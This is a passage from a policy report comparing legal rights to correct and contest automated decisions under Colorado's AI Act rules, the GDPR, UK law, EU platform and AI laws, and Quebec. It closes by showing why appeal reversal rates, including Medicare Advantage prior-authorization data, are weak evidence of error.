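- have enough information to understand the output's intended use, its material limitations, the kinds of input behind it and the main factors that produced it

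The Act does not define "primary evidence", but the term presumably means things like the lease or the letter clearing the applicant, rather than a score that summarises them. The landlord does not have to show source code, model weights or other trade secrets to the reviewer.

The ban on defaulting to the output is the closest the Act comes to a standard of review. A reviewer cannot uphold a refusal simply because the computer made it. But the ban does not clearly require full reconsideration, because a reviewer who studies the file and finds the 15-point deduction defensible has not defaulted to the output.

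### Correcting the data and deciding again

The Act provides for "reconsideration" but does not define it. The Colorado Department of Law, which Weiser runs, proposed a definition on 11 August 2026 in its draft *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules*. The provisions and examples here come from that draft. They show how officials understood the Act in August, but they are not law, and the department revised the draft twice before adopting rules.

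Draft Rule 7.3 would have let the applicant see her final score and every input about her. She could have learned that she scored 40 and that the system had counted two violations.

She would have used Rule 7.4 to correct one of them. The landlord could ask her for documents if it needed them to judge which version was accurate, but it had to explain why. If the entry came from someone else and the landlord had no documents to support it, her own statement was enough to get it corrected. Unlike California's rules, the draft had no rule for cases where both sides have documents and the evidence is evenly balanced.

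Rule 7.7 then let the applicant have the decision "re-performed" with the right information once the landlord had corrected the data, and it required the landlord to send her the result. Credit disputes and California's right to correct both lack this step. The applicant would still be refused after the recalculation, because removing the stranger's violation would give her 55 points.

The Act's commercial limit covers reconsideration as well as human review. A landlord who uses a simple formula could hardly claim that recalculating one score costs too much. An organisation would have a better argument if its system worked like Houston's teacher ratings, where one change affected everyone else's score.

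The August draft also called for pausing the adverse outcome "where possible" during a correction or review. A pause matters most to people who already have the home or benefit at stake. A tenant whose landlord has refused to renew her lease can stay in her home, and somebody on benefits can keep receiving them. Pausing the refusal of a new applicant for a flat would help her only if the landlord held the flat empty, possibly for the full 45 days that the draft allowed for a response. The draft did not explain whether "where possible" covered this.

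### Matching the review to the problem

The draft defined a meaningful review as one that could change the outcome. The reviewer had to work out from the person's request what kind of review could do that.

If the system seemed to have malfunctioned, the review might involve fixing it and deciding again. If it had worked as designed but lacked important information, used the wrong factors or handled an unusual case, the reviewer would probably have to look at evidence from the person affected. The draft illustrated this with two lease renewals and a store card.

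| Example | What the file contained | Review in the August draft | When a person would weigh the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lease renewal, cleared violations | Violations, but not the findings that the tenant was not at fault | Consider the tenant's evidence | Straight away |
| Lease renewal, spotless record | Accurate data showing no violations and no missed rent | Audit the system | If the system was faulty and the company could not fix it |
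| Store card | A credit score below the store's threshold | Check that the system worked | Not required |

In both lease examples, a property company uses a system to predict which low-income tenants will pay their rent, and declines to renew one tenant's lease. The tenant with recorded violations asks for her data and sees that it doesn't show that an investigation cleared her of some of them. Checking the software would be pointless because it would still lack that fact, so the reviewer should consider the evidence she sends.

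This avoids the argument over whether a cleared violation is a factual error, because the tenant only has to prove that the system lacked relevant information. The example doesn't include the result of the review. The reviewer has to decide whether the evidence changes the outcome, but the draft gave no guidance on how much a cleared violation should count.

The tenant with the spotless record has no facts to add or correct, and all her data favour her, so the reviewer suspects a fault in the system and orders an audit. If the audit finds a fault, the company can repair the system and run the decision again. If the company cannot repair it, the reviewer must consider her evidence "De Novo", meaning afresh.

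This order seems wrong. Auditing a statistical model can take specialists weeks, whereas reading a tenant's rent history takes a few minutes. The company could look at her evidence and renew the lease first, then investigate the system for the sake of other tenants. The example also omits the possibility that the audit finds nothing wrong and the system has just made a bad prediction about her. If nobody has to weigh the evidence in that case, a tenant who has always paid on time could lose her home.

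The store-card example suggests that a reviewer could uphold a decision without checking the evidence behind it. A shopper applies for a credit card at the till and the system turns her down. The reviewer confirms that the system worked and that her credit score was below the threshold, so the refusal stands. The draft explained that nobody had to examine the underlying evidence because the technology had "functioned as expected".

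Taken alone, that reason would also defeat the appeal of the tenant with the cleared violations, since her landlord's system did what its designers expected. The two examples are consistent if a reviewer can end the review because the system worked as designed, but only if the person hasn't pointed to anything relevant that it missed. On that reading, the rental applicant who was in hospital at the time of both violations should get a reviewer who considers her evidence. If she only thinks 15 points is too harsh for anybody, her case is closer to that of the shopper who thinks the store's threshold is too high. She could argue that the system considered the "wrong factors", but a landlord could reply that violations are a good factor and that she only dislikes their weight.

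The shopper might also have a wrong entry on her credit report. Checking that the store's system worked would not reveal the error, because the system would have applied the threshold correctly to a score based on bad data. She would have to dispute the entry with the credit bureau, get a new score and then ask the store to decide again.

### Reviewers and reasons

The August draft set stricter limits than California's rules on who could hear an appeal. Whenever feasible, the reviewer could not be the person who made the original decision or work under that person. Senior managers could not steer the result, and the organisation had to protect the reviewer from retaliation. Reviewers also had to understand the subject well enough to recognise when more evidence would help.

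Automated decision-making technology could not assist in the review. That would stop a landlord from asking a language model whether the appeal should succeed. A reviewer might still be able to use software to translate a letter or organise a long file, because the Act's definition of the technology excludes some tools used solely for such tasks. Reviewers also had to understand the original output, so the ban cannot have prevented them from seeing it.

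The organisation would have had to tell the applicant the decision, the kind of review it had carried out, the factors the reviewer considered and the reasons for the decision. Those reasons had to address her evidence specifically, not just repeat the system's general logic. The organisation also had to record what evidence the reviewer had, when the review took place and the reasons for its outcome. A regulator could use those records to identify a reviewer who had confirmed refusals too quickly to consider them properly, such as sixty in an hour.

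A less sensible provision in the draft treated a full reversal as a sign that the review had been meaningful, although people often override automated decisions without improving them. The reviewer's written reasons would be better evidence.

### When a review is too much to ask

The words "to the extent commercially reasonable" could have made human review almost optional. The Act does not define them, and an organisation that wants to save money will usually consider review expensive. The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Act Proposed Rules*, a statement of purpose issued with the August draft, described human review as something people would receive "in certain situations".

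The draft listed seven factors for deciding which situations those were:

- the kind of review
- how much harm the outcome causes
- whether anybody can reverse it
- how useful the primary evidence would be
- the organisation's size and capacity
- the extra cost and technical difficulty
- whether qualified reviewers are available

No factor was decisive. The organisation had to prove with specific evidence that a review was unreasonable, so a landlord could not just claim to be too busy.

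If a review takes two hours and costs the organisation $80, the expense is small compared with the harm of losing a home, but a shop might reasonably object to paying it for every refused store card. An audit could cost thousands of dollars, which is another reason to read the applicant's evidence first. The factors allow for these differences, but they give a small landlord little idea of what is required.

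The draft presumed that review was reasonable for a "severe and irreversible denial of a basic human need". Both lease examples applied this presumption because they concerned housing. That is convincing for a tenant about to lose her home, but less obvious for someone who was refused by one landlord and can apply for a similar flat nearby. The examples did not discuss whether such a refusal is irreversible.

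An organisation could overcome the presumption by showing that review was technically or financially impossible, or that it could not change the outcome. The last exception is risky because a landlord might decide that a letter about a cleared violation would make no difference, and so reject the appeal without hearing it. The exception would be safer if it covered only cases in which the applicant would still lose even if all her claims were true.

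### The October revision and hearing

According to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*, the department planned to circulate a revised draft by 23 September, but it came out on 6 October. In comments for the public hearing on 26 October, Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, describes several changes in the revised draft.

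The rules on access, correction and human review moved from 7.3, 7.4 and 7.7 to 8.3, 8.4 and 8.7. The interim draft added a Rule 6 on when a score influences a decision. Like the Act, it excluded scores and predictions from correction, but it still required organisations to disclose them.

If somebody else held the relevant data, the organisation would have had 15 days to give the consumer a list of everyone who held it, what kinds of data they had, and how to contact them. The list could help the rental applicant find where the stranger's violation came from and stop it reaching her next landlord. The Chamber replied that businesses could not trace data through all their suppliers that quickly. It proposed naming only the company that had supplied the data directly, and allowing 45 days. The longer deadline seems reasonable, but naming only the direct supplier could leave the applicant without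 contact details for whoever made the mistake.

The Chamber also wanted businesses to disclose the kinds of data behind a score but not the score itself, because rivals or fraudsters might use scores to work out how a model operates. That is a real risk if somebody collects many scores, but one person's score reveals little about the model. And an applicant who knows only that the landlord used "rental history" cannot check whether a correction changed the score.

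The Chamber argued that the draft's standards for reviewers went too far because the Act requires only a trained person with authority to override the decision. But the Act also requires the reviewer to consider primary evidence, understand the output and not default to it. The Chamber's objection is stronger if it refers to the protections against steering and retaliation, which do not appear in the Act. Officials could answer that reviewers who fear for their jobs have no real authority to override decisions.

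The Chamber also complained that the department had published no estimate of compliance costs. This complaint is fair, because the rules make cost one of the tests for whether somebody gets a review. The Chamber asked for at least twelve months to comply after the final rules are published. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that technology, banking and other business groups raised concerns at the hearing about the short timetable and possible conflicts with existing laws.

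Consumer advocates thought the draft was too weak. Kara Williams of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research and advocacy group, testified that many of the rules would let organisations keep avoiding responsibility. In written comments with two other groups, EPIC called the proposals a positive step but pointed to provisions that organisations could use to escape their duties. A comment by Kerry Thornhill, a graduate student, dealt more directly with appeals. According to Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, she asked for reasons specific to the decision, a form of reconsideration that people can use, and records of what the reviewer actually considered.

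### The rules adopted in November

The adopted rules keep several parts of the August draft. Staney reports that an organisation must confirm a request for human review within 10 days and finish the review within 45, and that AI "may not assist" in the review. An organisation has 15 days to answer a request for more information about the system, whereas in August the department had proposed an immediate answer online and ten business days for requests by post or email.

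The rule on when a score counts as influencing a decision also changed, which affects who can ask for a review. In October, the department proposed presuming influence if the decision maker had seen the output and the decision matched it. The Chamber objected that an agent might have her own good reasons for reaching the same answer as the computer. In the adopted version that Staney quotes, the presumption applies when the system produces an output such as a score or recommendation about a person and the organisation looks at it before or while deciding. A decision that went against the output is now one kind of evidence that can rebut the presumption.

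The Chamber may have won the argument about matching decisions without getting a narrower rule. An employer can rebut the presumption with evidence that the person deciding had the authority, expertise and time to review substantial information besides the score, and did so. In one of the adopted examples, a hiring manager sees each candidate's score but also reads work samples and holds interviews. The rules presume that the score influenced her, but her employer can probably rebut this with evidence of her review. An employer cannot rebut the presumption if its manager simply picks whoever the system ranked first and considers no other evidence.

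An organisation that rebuts the presumption that the score mattered may therefore owe no appeal. A Californian business also owes none if a qualified person makes the decision, but in Colorado the organisation must first overcome that presumption. Staney, who writes for recruiters, doubts that many hiring teams could produce the evidence to do so today.

The Chamber had also asked the department to confirm that the Act doesn't cover simple threshold checks and "if-then" rules, because they involve no discretion. The Act would then not have covered the invented landlord's formula, although an applicant whose file lists someone else's violation needs a correction just as much when the calculation is simple.

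### Enforcement and the xAI lawsuit

Only the attorney general can enforce these rights. The Act does not give applicants a new right to sue, though they keep any rights they have under other laws. Before taking an organisation to court, the attorney general must usually give it 60 days to fix the violation, if it can be fixed. This requirement does not apply to knowing or repeated violations, and it expires in 2030. A landlord who ignored a request for review could therefore wait for the attorney general's notice, carry out the review and normally avoid a penalty, but by then someone else might be living in the flat.

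The attorney general's office will also have little extra staff time to find such cases. The legislature gave it $46,190 for the first year, assuming the Act would require another two-fifths of a full-time employee. In a letter with the October draft, the department wrote that it would focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while organisations adapted.

In April 2026, xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, sued over Colorado's 2024 law. The state replaced that law the following month, but the case continued. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reported that enforcement of the new Act was suspended in early October. According to Staney, the court order was still in force on 3 December and lasts until two weeks after the judge rules.

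The order delays enforcement of the Act, but the Act still takes effect on 1 January. From then, a refused applicant can ask for a correction and a human review, and organisations that intend to follow the law will have to answer her. If her landlord ignores the request, the attorney general cannot enforce the Act against the landlord until the order ends.

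## Rights to contest in the European Union, the United Kingdom and Quebec

Since May 2018, people in the European Union have had a right to contest some automated decisions about them under Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. This right is separate from the Article 16 right to correct inaccurate data. The United Kingdom kept the right to contest after leaving the EU and rewrote it in 2025. Neither law defines "contest", so it is unclear whether a rental applicant whose file is accurate can require anyone to reconsider the decision.

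### What Article 22 adds to correction

Article 22 of the GDPR applies when an organisation bases a decision about someone solely on automated processing, and the decision has legal effects or affects the person "similarly significantly". The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. A refused tenancy would probably count too.

An organisation may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. When the organisation relies on a contract or on consent, Article 22(3) requires it to let the person at least obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision.

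Article 16 would let the rental applicant remove the stranger's violation from her file, but it does not require the landlord to make the decision again. Article 22(3) also lets her object that 15 points is too harsh and tell a human reviewer about her stay in hospital, even though that corrects nothing in the file.

Oddly, Article 22(3) covers people whose automated refusal was lawful. A landlord with a few dozen applications a year could have an agent read them all, and would struggle to show that refusing people by software alone was necessary for a contract. If the landlord could not show this, the refusal would be illegal. The applicant could complain to a data protection authority or sue, but neither would lead directly to a new decision about the flat.

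The word "solely" limits the right further. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, quotes the European data protection authorities' guidelines, which require human involvement to be meaningful and "not a token review". So a landlord cannot avoid Article 22 by having an agent click "confirm" on every refusal. But if the agent reads the whole file and agrees with the score, the applicant loses the right to contest, much as she would lose her appeal in California.

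In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €825 million, the largest penalty so far for leaving people out of such decisions. According to Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026), Uber's systems could flag drivers for suspected fraud or low customer ratings and suspend them, and persistently low ratings could permanently end a driver's account. The authority found that Uber had neither informed drivers properly nor provided adequate human review. Uber said it would appeal.

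The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and covered the years 2018 to 2022, so the fine came more than three years after the conduct it punished. Because the case concerned missing reviews, it does not settle what a reviewer has to do. Privacy Track's *Automated Recruitment* reports that the EU's data protection authorities have chosen automated recruitment for their next joint enforcement campaign, so this question may receive more attention in 2027.

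### SCHUFA and the score as a decision

Many organisations buy scores from somebody else, so it can be unclear whom to appeal to. The EU Court of Justice (CJEU) dealt with this in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit bureau. A lender had refused a loan to a woman identified in court papers as OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked the bureau to show her its data and erase entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

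In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU held that a credit bureau's calculation of a credit score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. The German court that referred the case had found that a bank refused the loan in almost every case where the score was too low. The CJEU judges worried that, under a narrower reading, the bureau could explain the score but would have no duty to, while the lender might have that duty but lack the information.

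The ruling also confirmed that Article 22 is a prohibition, which applies even if nobody objects. A bureau whose customers rely heavily on its scores can therefore produce them only under one of the three exceptions. If it relies on a national law, that law must give people at least the three rights in Article 22(3).

This helps the person find someone who understands the score, but the bureau can change only the score. Suppose the rental applicant's landlord had bought her score of 40 from a screening company. A reviewer there might agree that a violation she was cleared of should not count, and send the landlord a better score. The ruling does not oblige the landlord to reconsider her application, so she could win her appeal and still be refused the flat. Americans face the same problem after a successful credit dispute.

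It is also unclear how much reliance is enough. A landlord who treats the score as one of four factors is a harder case than a bank that follows it almost every time. The judges were also considering a score that one organisation passes to another. If the landlord calculates the score and an agent relies on it, a court would probably ask whether the agent's involvement was meaningful. An applicant may therefore be better protected when the landlord buys a score than when the landlord calculates one.

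### Dun & Bradstreet and the explanation

A mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer known as CK a contract costing €10 a month, because an automated assessment by the credit company Dun & Bradstreet found that she could not afford it. When she asked for an explanation, Dun & Bradstreet sent her information that suggested her credit was very good. It said only that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting".

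A court in Vienna asked an expert what information CK would need. The expert's list included her data, the formula, the value the company had given her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. To let her check this information, the company would also have to list scores produced by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU held that CK had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The company could not satisfy this by sending her a complex formula or describing every step, because neither would be short and intelligible enough. She had to be able to understand which of her data it had used and how. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

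Although an explanation of this kind can hide a wrong entry, the CJEU treated checking the data as a separate right, which comes from the ordinary right of access. If the rental applicant uses both rights, she can see the two violations and learn that they mattered.

She may still not find out how much they mattered. To argue that she lost too many points for a violation, she needs to know at least roughly how many she lost. As in California, a company with a complex model could give her a truthful explanation that didn't help her argue about weights.

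A company that considers part of the explanation a trade secret can no longer decide on its own to withhold it. It must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the person's and decides how much she may see. The ruling also stopped Austria from applying a rule that normally denied people access when it would reveal a business secret.

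Getting an explanation can still take far longer than most people could wait for a flat or a phone. An Austrian court found in October 2019 that Dun & Bradstreet owed CK a better explanation, and she was still trying to enforce that decision when the CJEU ruled in February 2025. The process may now be faster, as Rijo reports that in May 2025 an Austrian court applied the ruling and gave a credit agency four weeks to supply the information.

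### Whether contesting means deciding again

Once a person has the explanation, her right to contest the decision could plausibly be read in three ways. The organisation might only have to check for wrong inputs, or it might have to consider her arguments and decide whether to change the result. On the widest reading, it would have to decide the whole case again without deferring to the score.

The first view makes the right almost pointless, since people could already correct their data under Article 16. It also fits badly with the SCHUFA ruling, in which the CJEU listed the correction of inaccuracies and the right to challenge the decision as separate safeguards that a national law must provide.

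The Dun & Bradstreet ruling provides another argument against limiting challenges to the inputs. The CJEU held that the main purpose of the explanation is to let people express their views and contest the decision. If they could challenge only the inputs, they would mostly need to see those inputs and would have less need for an explanation of the reasoning. This argument is suggestive but not conclusive, because a company could reply that the explanation also helps people spot a malfunction or work out which wrong input mattered.

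The data protection authorities' guidelines support at least the second view. Under them, the reviewer should have the authority and ability to change the decision, and should thoroughly assess all the relevant data, including anything the person adds. The legal scholars Isak Mendoza and Lee Bygrave similarly compare contesting a decision to an appeal in *The Right Not to be Subject to Automated Decisions Based on Profiling* (2017), and argue that the organisation must at least hear the challenge and consider its merits.

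The argument for a narrower right is based on the purpose of data protection law. If Wachter and Mittelstadt are right that rulings such as *Nowak* leave the review of an organisation's reasoning to other areas of law, Article 22 gives an applicant little basis for arguing that a decision was wrong. The GDPR also contains no test for when a private lender should approve a loan.

The law also sets few procedural requirements. Article 22 calls for human intervention "on the part of the controller", the organisation responsible for the data, so the reviewer need not be independent. Another article gives organisations a month to respond to a request, with up to two more for difficult ones, and requires them to give reasons if they take no action. A company could argue that reviewing a decision and upholding it counts as action, so it need not give reasons.

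The second view seems the best reading. A company that rejects every complaint unless it identifies a wrong input does not let people contest decisions in any useful sense. But it is hard to read "contest" as requiring a reviewer to ignore the first decision. A reviewer who listens to the rental applicant, considers her hospital stay and decides that the 15-point deduction is reasonable has probably complied. Kaminski and Urban's description of the right as "barely articulated" still fits.

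A court may not fully reconsider an automated decision. The CJEU noted that courts must fully review a data protection authority's decision on a complaint. But they review whether the organisation followed data protection law, so even in a full review the judge may have no power to decide whether OQ should have got her loan.

### The proposal to rewrite Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify the EU's digital laws. The proposal would replace the "right not to be subject" to automated decisions with a list of conditions under which organisations may make them. AK Europa (2026), which represents Austrian workers' interests in Brussels, objected that this moved away from a general ban.

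The Commission also wanted to make clear that an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if a human could have made the same decision. This clarification would probably affect more people than the new opening words. The landlord with a few dozen applications could then use software alone to refuse applicants with much less legal risk.

National governments, which negotiate through the Council of the EU, have resisted some of this. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, says in *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that an early Council text appeared to remove the changes to Article 22's structure. Barczentewicz (2026), in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, describes a later draft from May that brought back much of the rewrite but kept the "right not to be subject". It moved the point about contracts into the preamble, which can guide courts but does not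 bind them. It also called for the board of EU data protection authorities to write guidelines on the criteria for these decisions. Barczentewicz, who favours the Commission's version, complains that this gives more power to regulators who already read the GDPR too broadly.

The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced on 21 October that the Council had agreed its negotiating position. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reported the next day that talks between the EU institutions could begin only after the European Parliament had agreed its own position. The current Article 22 stays in force until the institutions pass a new one.

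Neither the Commission's proposal nor the changes that Barczentewicz describes would define "contest". If the final law allows more automated decisions, more people will depend on a right to contest whose meaning is still uncertain.

### The United Kingdom's new default

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK's version of the GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D, a replacement that Rijo dates to 5 February 2026. The UK now generally allows organisations to make significant decisions by software alone if they provide safeguards, a change the EU is still debating. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity.

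Article 22A treats a decision as solely automated if no human was meaningfully involved in it. Anyone judging this must consider, among other things, how far the decision depended on profiling, which means using software to evaluate or predict things about a person. Article 22C then requires the organisation to:

- give the person information about the decision
- let her make representations about it
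- let her obtain human intervention
- let her contest it

Article 22D allows ministers to make regulations about what counts as meaningful involvement and about the safeguards.

The rental applicant can no longer object that the landlord had no special reason to automate the refusal, but the safeguards now apply to every significant decision that software makes alone, whatever the legal ground for using her data. Whether she is better off depends largely on what happens when she contests the refusal, and the new articles are as vague about this as the old one. They list contesting a decision separately from making representations, so it presumably means more than having someone read her objections. But they still set no standard of review and do not require the reviewer to give reasons for upholding a refusal.

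The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, gave more detail in its guidance on AI, which it wrote under the old Article 22. It expects reviewers to be active, not token, to have the authority and competence to go against the system's recommendation, and to weigh that recommendation alongside all the available data and other relevant factors. These expectations fit the new wording about meaningful involvement well. A reviewer who may only confirm that the inputs were accurate would not meet them.

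The same guidance advises organisations to record when people contest decisions and whether the result changed, and to consider changing the system if people often succeed. This would help with general faults, which a successful individual appeal can leave in place. The new articles do not expressly require either step.

The SCHUFA ruling came after the UK left the EU, so British courts may take it into account but do not have to follow it. Someone whose lender relied on a credit bureau's score may need to show that the lender's own staff were not meaningfully involved in the decision. The requirement to consider profiling should help them, since it directs attention to how far the score had already determined the outcome.

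### Platform workers

Lawmakers have written more specific rights for some groups. The EU's Platform Work Directive protects people who find work through apps, such as drivers and couriers. EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law, and a worker will normally need that law to use these rights against a private platform.

Under the directive, a human must decide whether to restrict, suspend or close a worker's account. Article 11 adds a review after the decision. The platform must explain decisions that an automated system made or supported, and provide a contact person with the training and authority to discuss the facts and reasons. For serious decisions, such as suspending an account or refusing to pay for work, it must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect.

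The worker can ask the platform to review the decision, and the platform must give a precise, well-supported written reply within two weeks. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it promptly or, if that is impossible, offer compensation. It must also take steps to prevent similar decisions, which may include changing the system or no longer using it.

This is much better than Article 22 because it covers decisions that software only supported, so a platform cannot end the right to review by involving a manager. It also connects the individual case to the system that produced it. But the platform has a duty to put a decision right only if the decision infringed the worker's rights. If a driver accepts that Uber could lawfully suspend her for low ratings but thinks a month was too long, she is entitled to a proper answer, but it is not clear that she is entitled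 to a new decision.

### Social media users

Article 20 of the Digital Services Act, an EU law on online services, comes closer to full reconsideration. When a platform removes a post, limits its visibility or suspends an account because the content is illegal or breaks the platform's rules, the user has at least six months to complain free of charge. The smallest companies are mostly exempt.

The article also requires the platform to reverse its decision if a complaint gives it sufficient grounds to think that the post was neither illegal nor against its rules, or shows that the user's conduct did not justify the measure. Users can therefore dispute the platform's judgement as well as the facts. For example, a user can admit writing the post and still argue that it was satire, or that a permanent ban was too severe.

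The platform must give reasons for its decision. It may not decide by automated means alone, and suitably qualified staff must supervise these decisions, although software can still do much of the work. A user who loses can go to a certified outside body, but that body's decision does not bind the platform.

The reviewer still applies the platform's own rules, so users cannot use this procedure to argue that a rule is foolish. The platform's published rules also make a detailed right of appeal possible, because a reviewer can compare a post with them. Landlords usually publish no equivalent. Restoring a post also takes nothing from other users, whereas giving one applicant the only vacant flat means refusing it to somebody else.

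### Correction and observations in Quebec

Quebec combines the two kinds of complaint in one provision. Since September 2023, section 12.1 of its privacy law for private organisations has applied to decisions based exclusively on automated processing. The organisation must tell the person that it made the decision this way by the time it tells her the result. If she asks, it must also tell her which personal information it used, the reasons and main factors behind the decision, and that she has a right to have the information corrected.

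The rental applicant must also have the chance to submit observations to a member of staff who is "in a position to review the decision". She could therefore learn about the two violations and how they affected the decision, have the one that belonged to a stranger corrected, and send that person her hospital records. She would not have to know in advance whether her complaint was about a fact or a judgement. Because the notice comes with the refusal at the latest, she would know that the decision was automated by the time she had reason to contest it.

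The organisation has to correct a wrong entry, but section 12.1 does not expressly require it to make the decision again. The member of staff must be able to review the decision, which falls short of a duty to review it. If the observations make no difference, the member of staff does not have to explain why. As in the EU and the UK, the right does not apply if a person was genuinely involved in the original decision.

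### An explanation without an appeal

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act applies more widely, including to decisions in which a human made the final choice, but it requires the organisation only to explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. It covers people who suffer a significant adverse decision based on the output of certain high-risk systems, including many of those used for hiring, credit and public benefits. The list of high-risk systems does not name private tenancies. According to Barczentewicz, EU negotiators agreed in May 2026 to postpone the main duties for these systems to December 2027.

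Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation but no right to appeal. A job applicant could learn that an AI system had ranked her 40th because of a gap in her employment, and that a recruiter had followed the ranking. She would then need another law, or the employer's goodwill, to get anyone to consider the reason for the gap.

| Law | Correction | Re-run | Human review | Full reconsideration |
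|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 16 and 22 | Yes | Not expressly | Yes, if the decision was solely automated | Possible, but not clearly required |
| UK GDPR, Articles 16 and 22A to 22D | Yes | Not expressly | Yes, if the decision was solely automated | Possible, but not clearly required |
| Platform Work Directive, Article 11 | Through the GDPR | Not expressly | Yes, even if software only supported the decision | Not clearly; the platform must put right decisions that infringed the worker's rights |
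| Digital Services Act, Article 20 | Through the GDPR | Not expressly | Yes, under qualified staff | Largely, but under the platform's own rules |
| Quebec, section 12.1 | Yes | Not expressly | A chance to submit observations to someone able to review the decision | Possible, but not required |
| AI Act, Article 86 | No | No | No | No |

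## What reversal rates and failed systems show

The reversal rate is the share of appealed decisions that reviewers change. It is weak evidence of how good a system's decisions are or how well its appeals work, because it leaves out every decision that nobody appealed. Critics still often quote a high rate as proof that the decisions are bad, and organisations may quote the same figure as proof that their appeals work.

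Suppose a landlord refuses 1,000 applicants, 100 of them appeal, and reviewers reverse 80 of those refusals. Suppose also that the reviewers are always right. Then 80 refusals were wrong, 20 were right, and nobody knows about the other 900. If all 900 were right, 8% of the refusals were wrong. If all 900 were wrong, the figure is 98%. In general, if a is the share of refusals that people appeal and v is the reversal rate, the share of wrong refusals lies between

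a × v and 1 − a × (1 − v).

The gap between these two limits is always 1 − a, the share of people who did not appeal. A higher reversal rate moves the range up but doesn't narrow it.

The true figure will be nearer the bottom of the range if people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. But some people with strong cases don't appeal, because they never learn about the mistake or have already found another flat. The landlord could estimate the figure by checking a random sample of the refusals that nobody appealed. If 10 out of 100 were wrong, the best estimate would be 170 wrong refusals in total, or 17%, with a margin of error from about 13% to 24%.

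Reviewers also make mistakes. They may reverse a sound decision out of sympathy, or because the applicant produces a document that the landlord never had. If reviewers defer to the score, as people did in several of the studies of human oversight, a bad system can have a low reversal rate.

### Denied treatment in Medicare Advantage

Medicare Advantage plans are the private alternative to traditional Medicare, the US public health insurance for older and disabled people. The insurers that run them require doctors to get approval before giving certain treatments. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), an analysis by the health policy research organisation KFF, found that insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests in 2024. Patients and doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7%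 of the appealed denials. By the formula above, between 9% and 98% of all the denials were wrong.

KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) gives a 2025 reversal rate of 67% at the six largest insurers, ranging from 40% at Kaiser Permanente to over 90% at Centene. This figure leaves out urgent requests and smaller insurers, so it does not show that the rate fell. Insurers did not have to publish how many appeals they received in 2025, so 2024 is the latest year with a known appeal rate.

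Many of these denials were not automated. Insurers' clinical staff review the requests, according to *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022), an audit by the US health department's inspector general. Insurers also use AI for this work, but the published figures do not show which denials involved it. A bill in Congress would make Medicare Advantage plans report how many requests they approved or denied using technology such as AI.

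The figures also do not show how many reversals happened because the first request lacked documents. KFF mentions this as a possible explanation, but insurers do not have to report why they reverse denials. Even a count of appeals that included new documents could mislead. In one case in the audit, a cancer patient waited five weeks for a scan until her doctor appealed and sent more information. The inspector general's physicians found that the original request already contained enough. Another insurer refused a treatment because it wanted records that were already in its file.

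The audit is useful mainly because it sampled denials whether or not anyone had appealed them. The inspector general took a random sample of 250 denials that 15 large insurers had issued in one week of June 2019, removed some ineligible cases, and had coding experts and physicians check the rest. The inspector general estimated that 13% of the denied requests met Medicare's coverage rules. That year, patients and doctors appealed 7.5% of denials and won more than eight in ten appeals. Based on the appeals alone, the share of denied requests that met the rules could have been anywhere from about 6% to 99%.

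The audit therefore suggests that people with good cases were much more likely to appeal. But insurers had reversed only about a quarter of the mistaken denials within three months. The sample is small and old, and what counts as a mistake is open to dispute. Many of the denials followed insurers' own stricter criteria, such as requiring an X-ray before a more advanced scan, and HHS OIG could not tell whether the government would have allowed those criteria.

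KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) reports more recent figures from the inspector general for three kinds of facility that provide care after a hospital stay. The last column below is the appeal rate multiplied by the reversal rate.

| Care requested | Requests denied | Denials appealed | Appeals reversed | Reversals as a share of all denials |
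|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term care hospital | 65% | 36% | 36% | 13% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation | 54% | 31% | 43% | 13% |
| Skilled nursing facility | 12% | 18% | 95% | 17% |

The proven share of wrong denials is only slightly higher where the reversal rate was 95% than where it was 36%, because fewer people appealed in the first case. HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) concludes that insurers initially denied some patients necessary nursing care, and raises concerns about the denials that nobody appealed. The contractor naviHealth, owned by the insurer UnitedHealth, processed half of the nursing requests, and insurers reversed 97% of its appealed denials.

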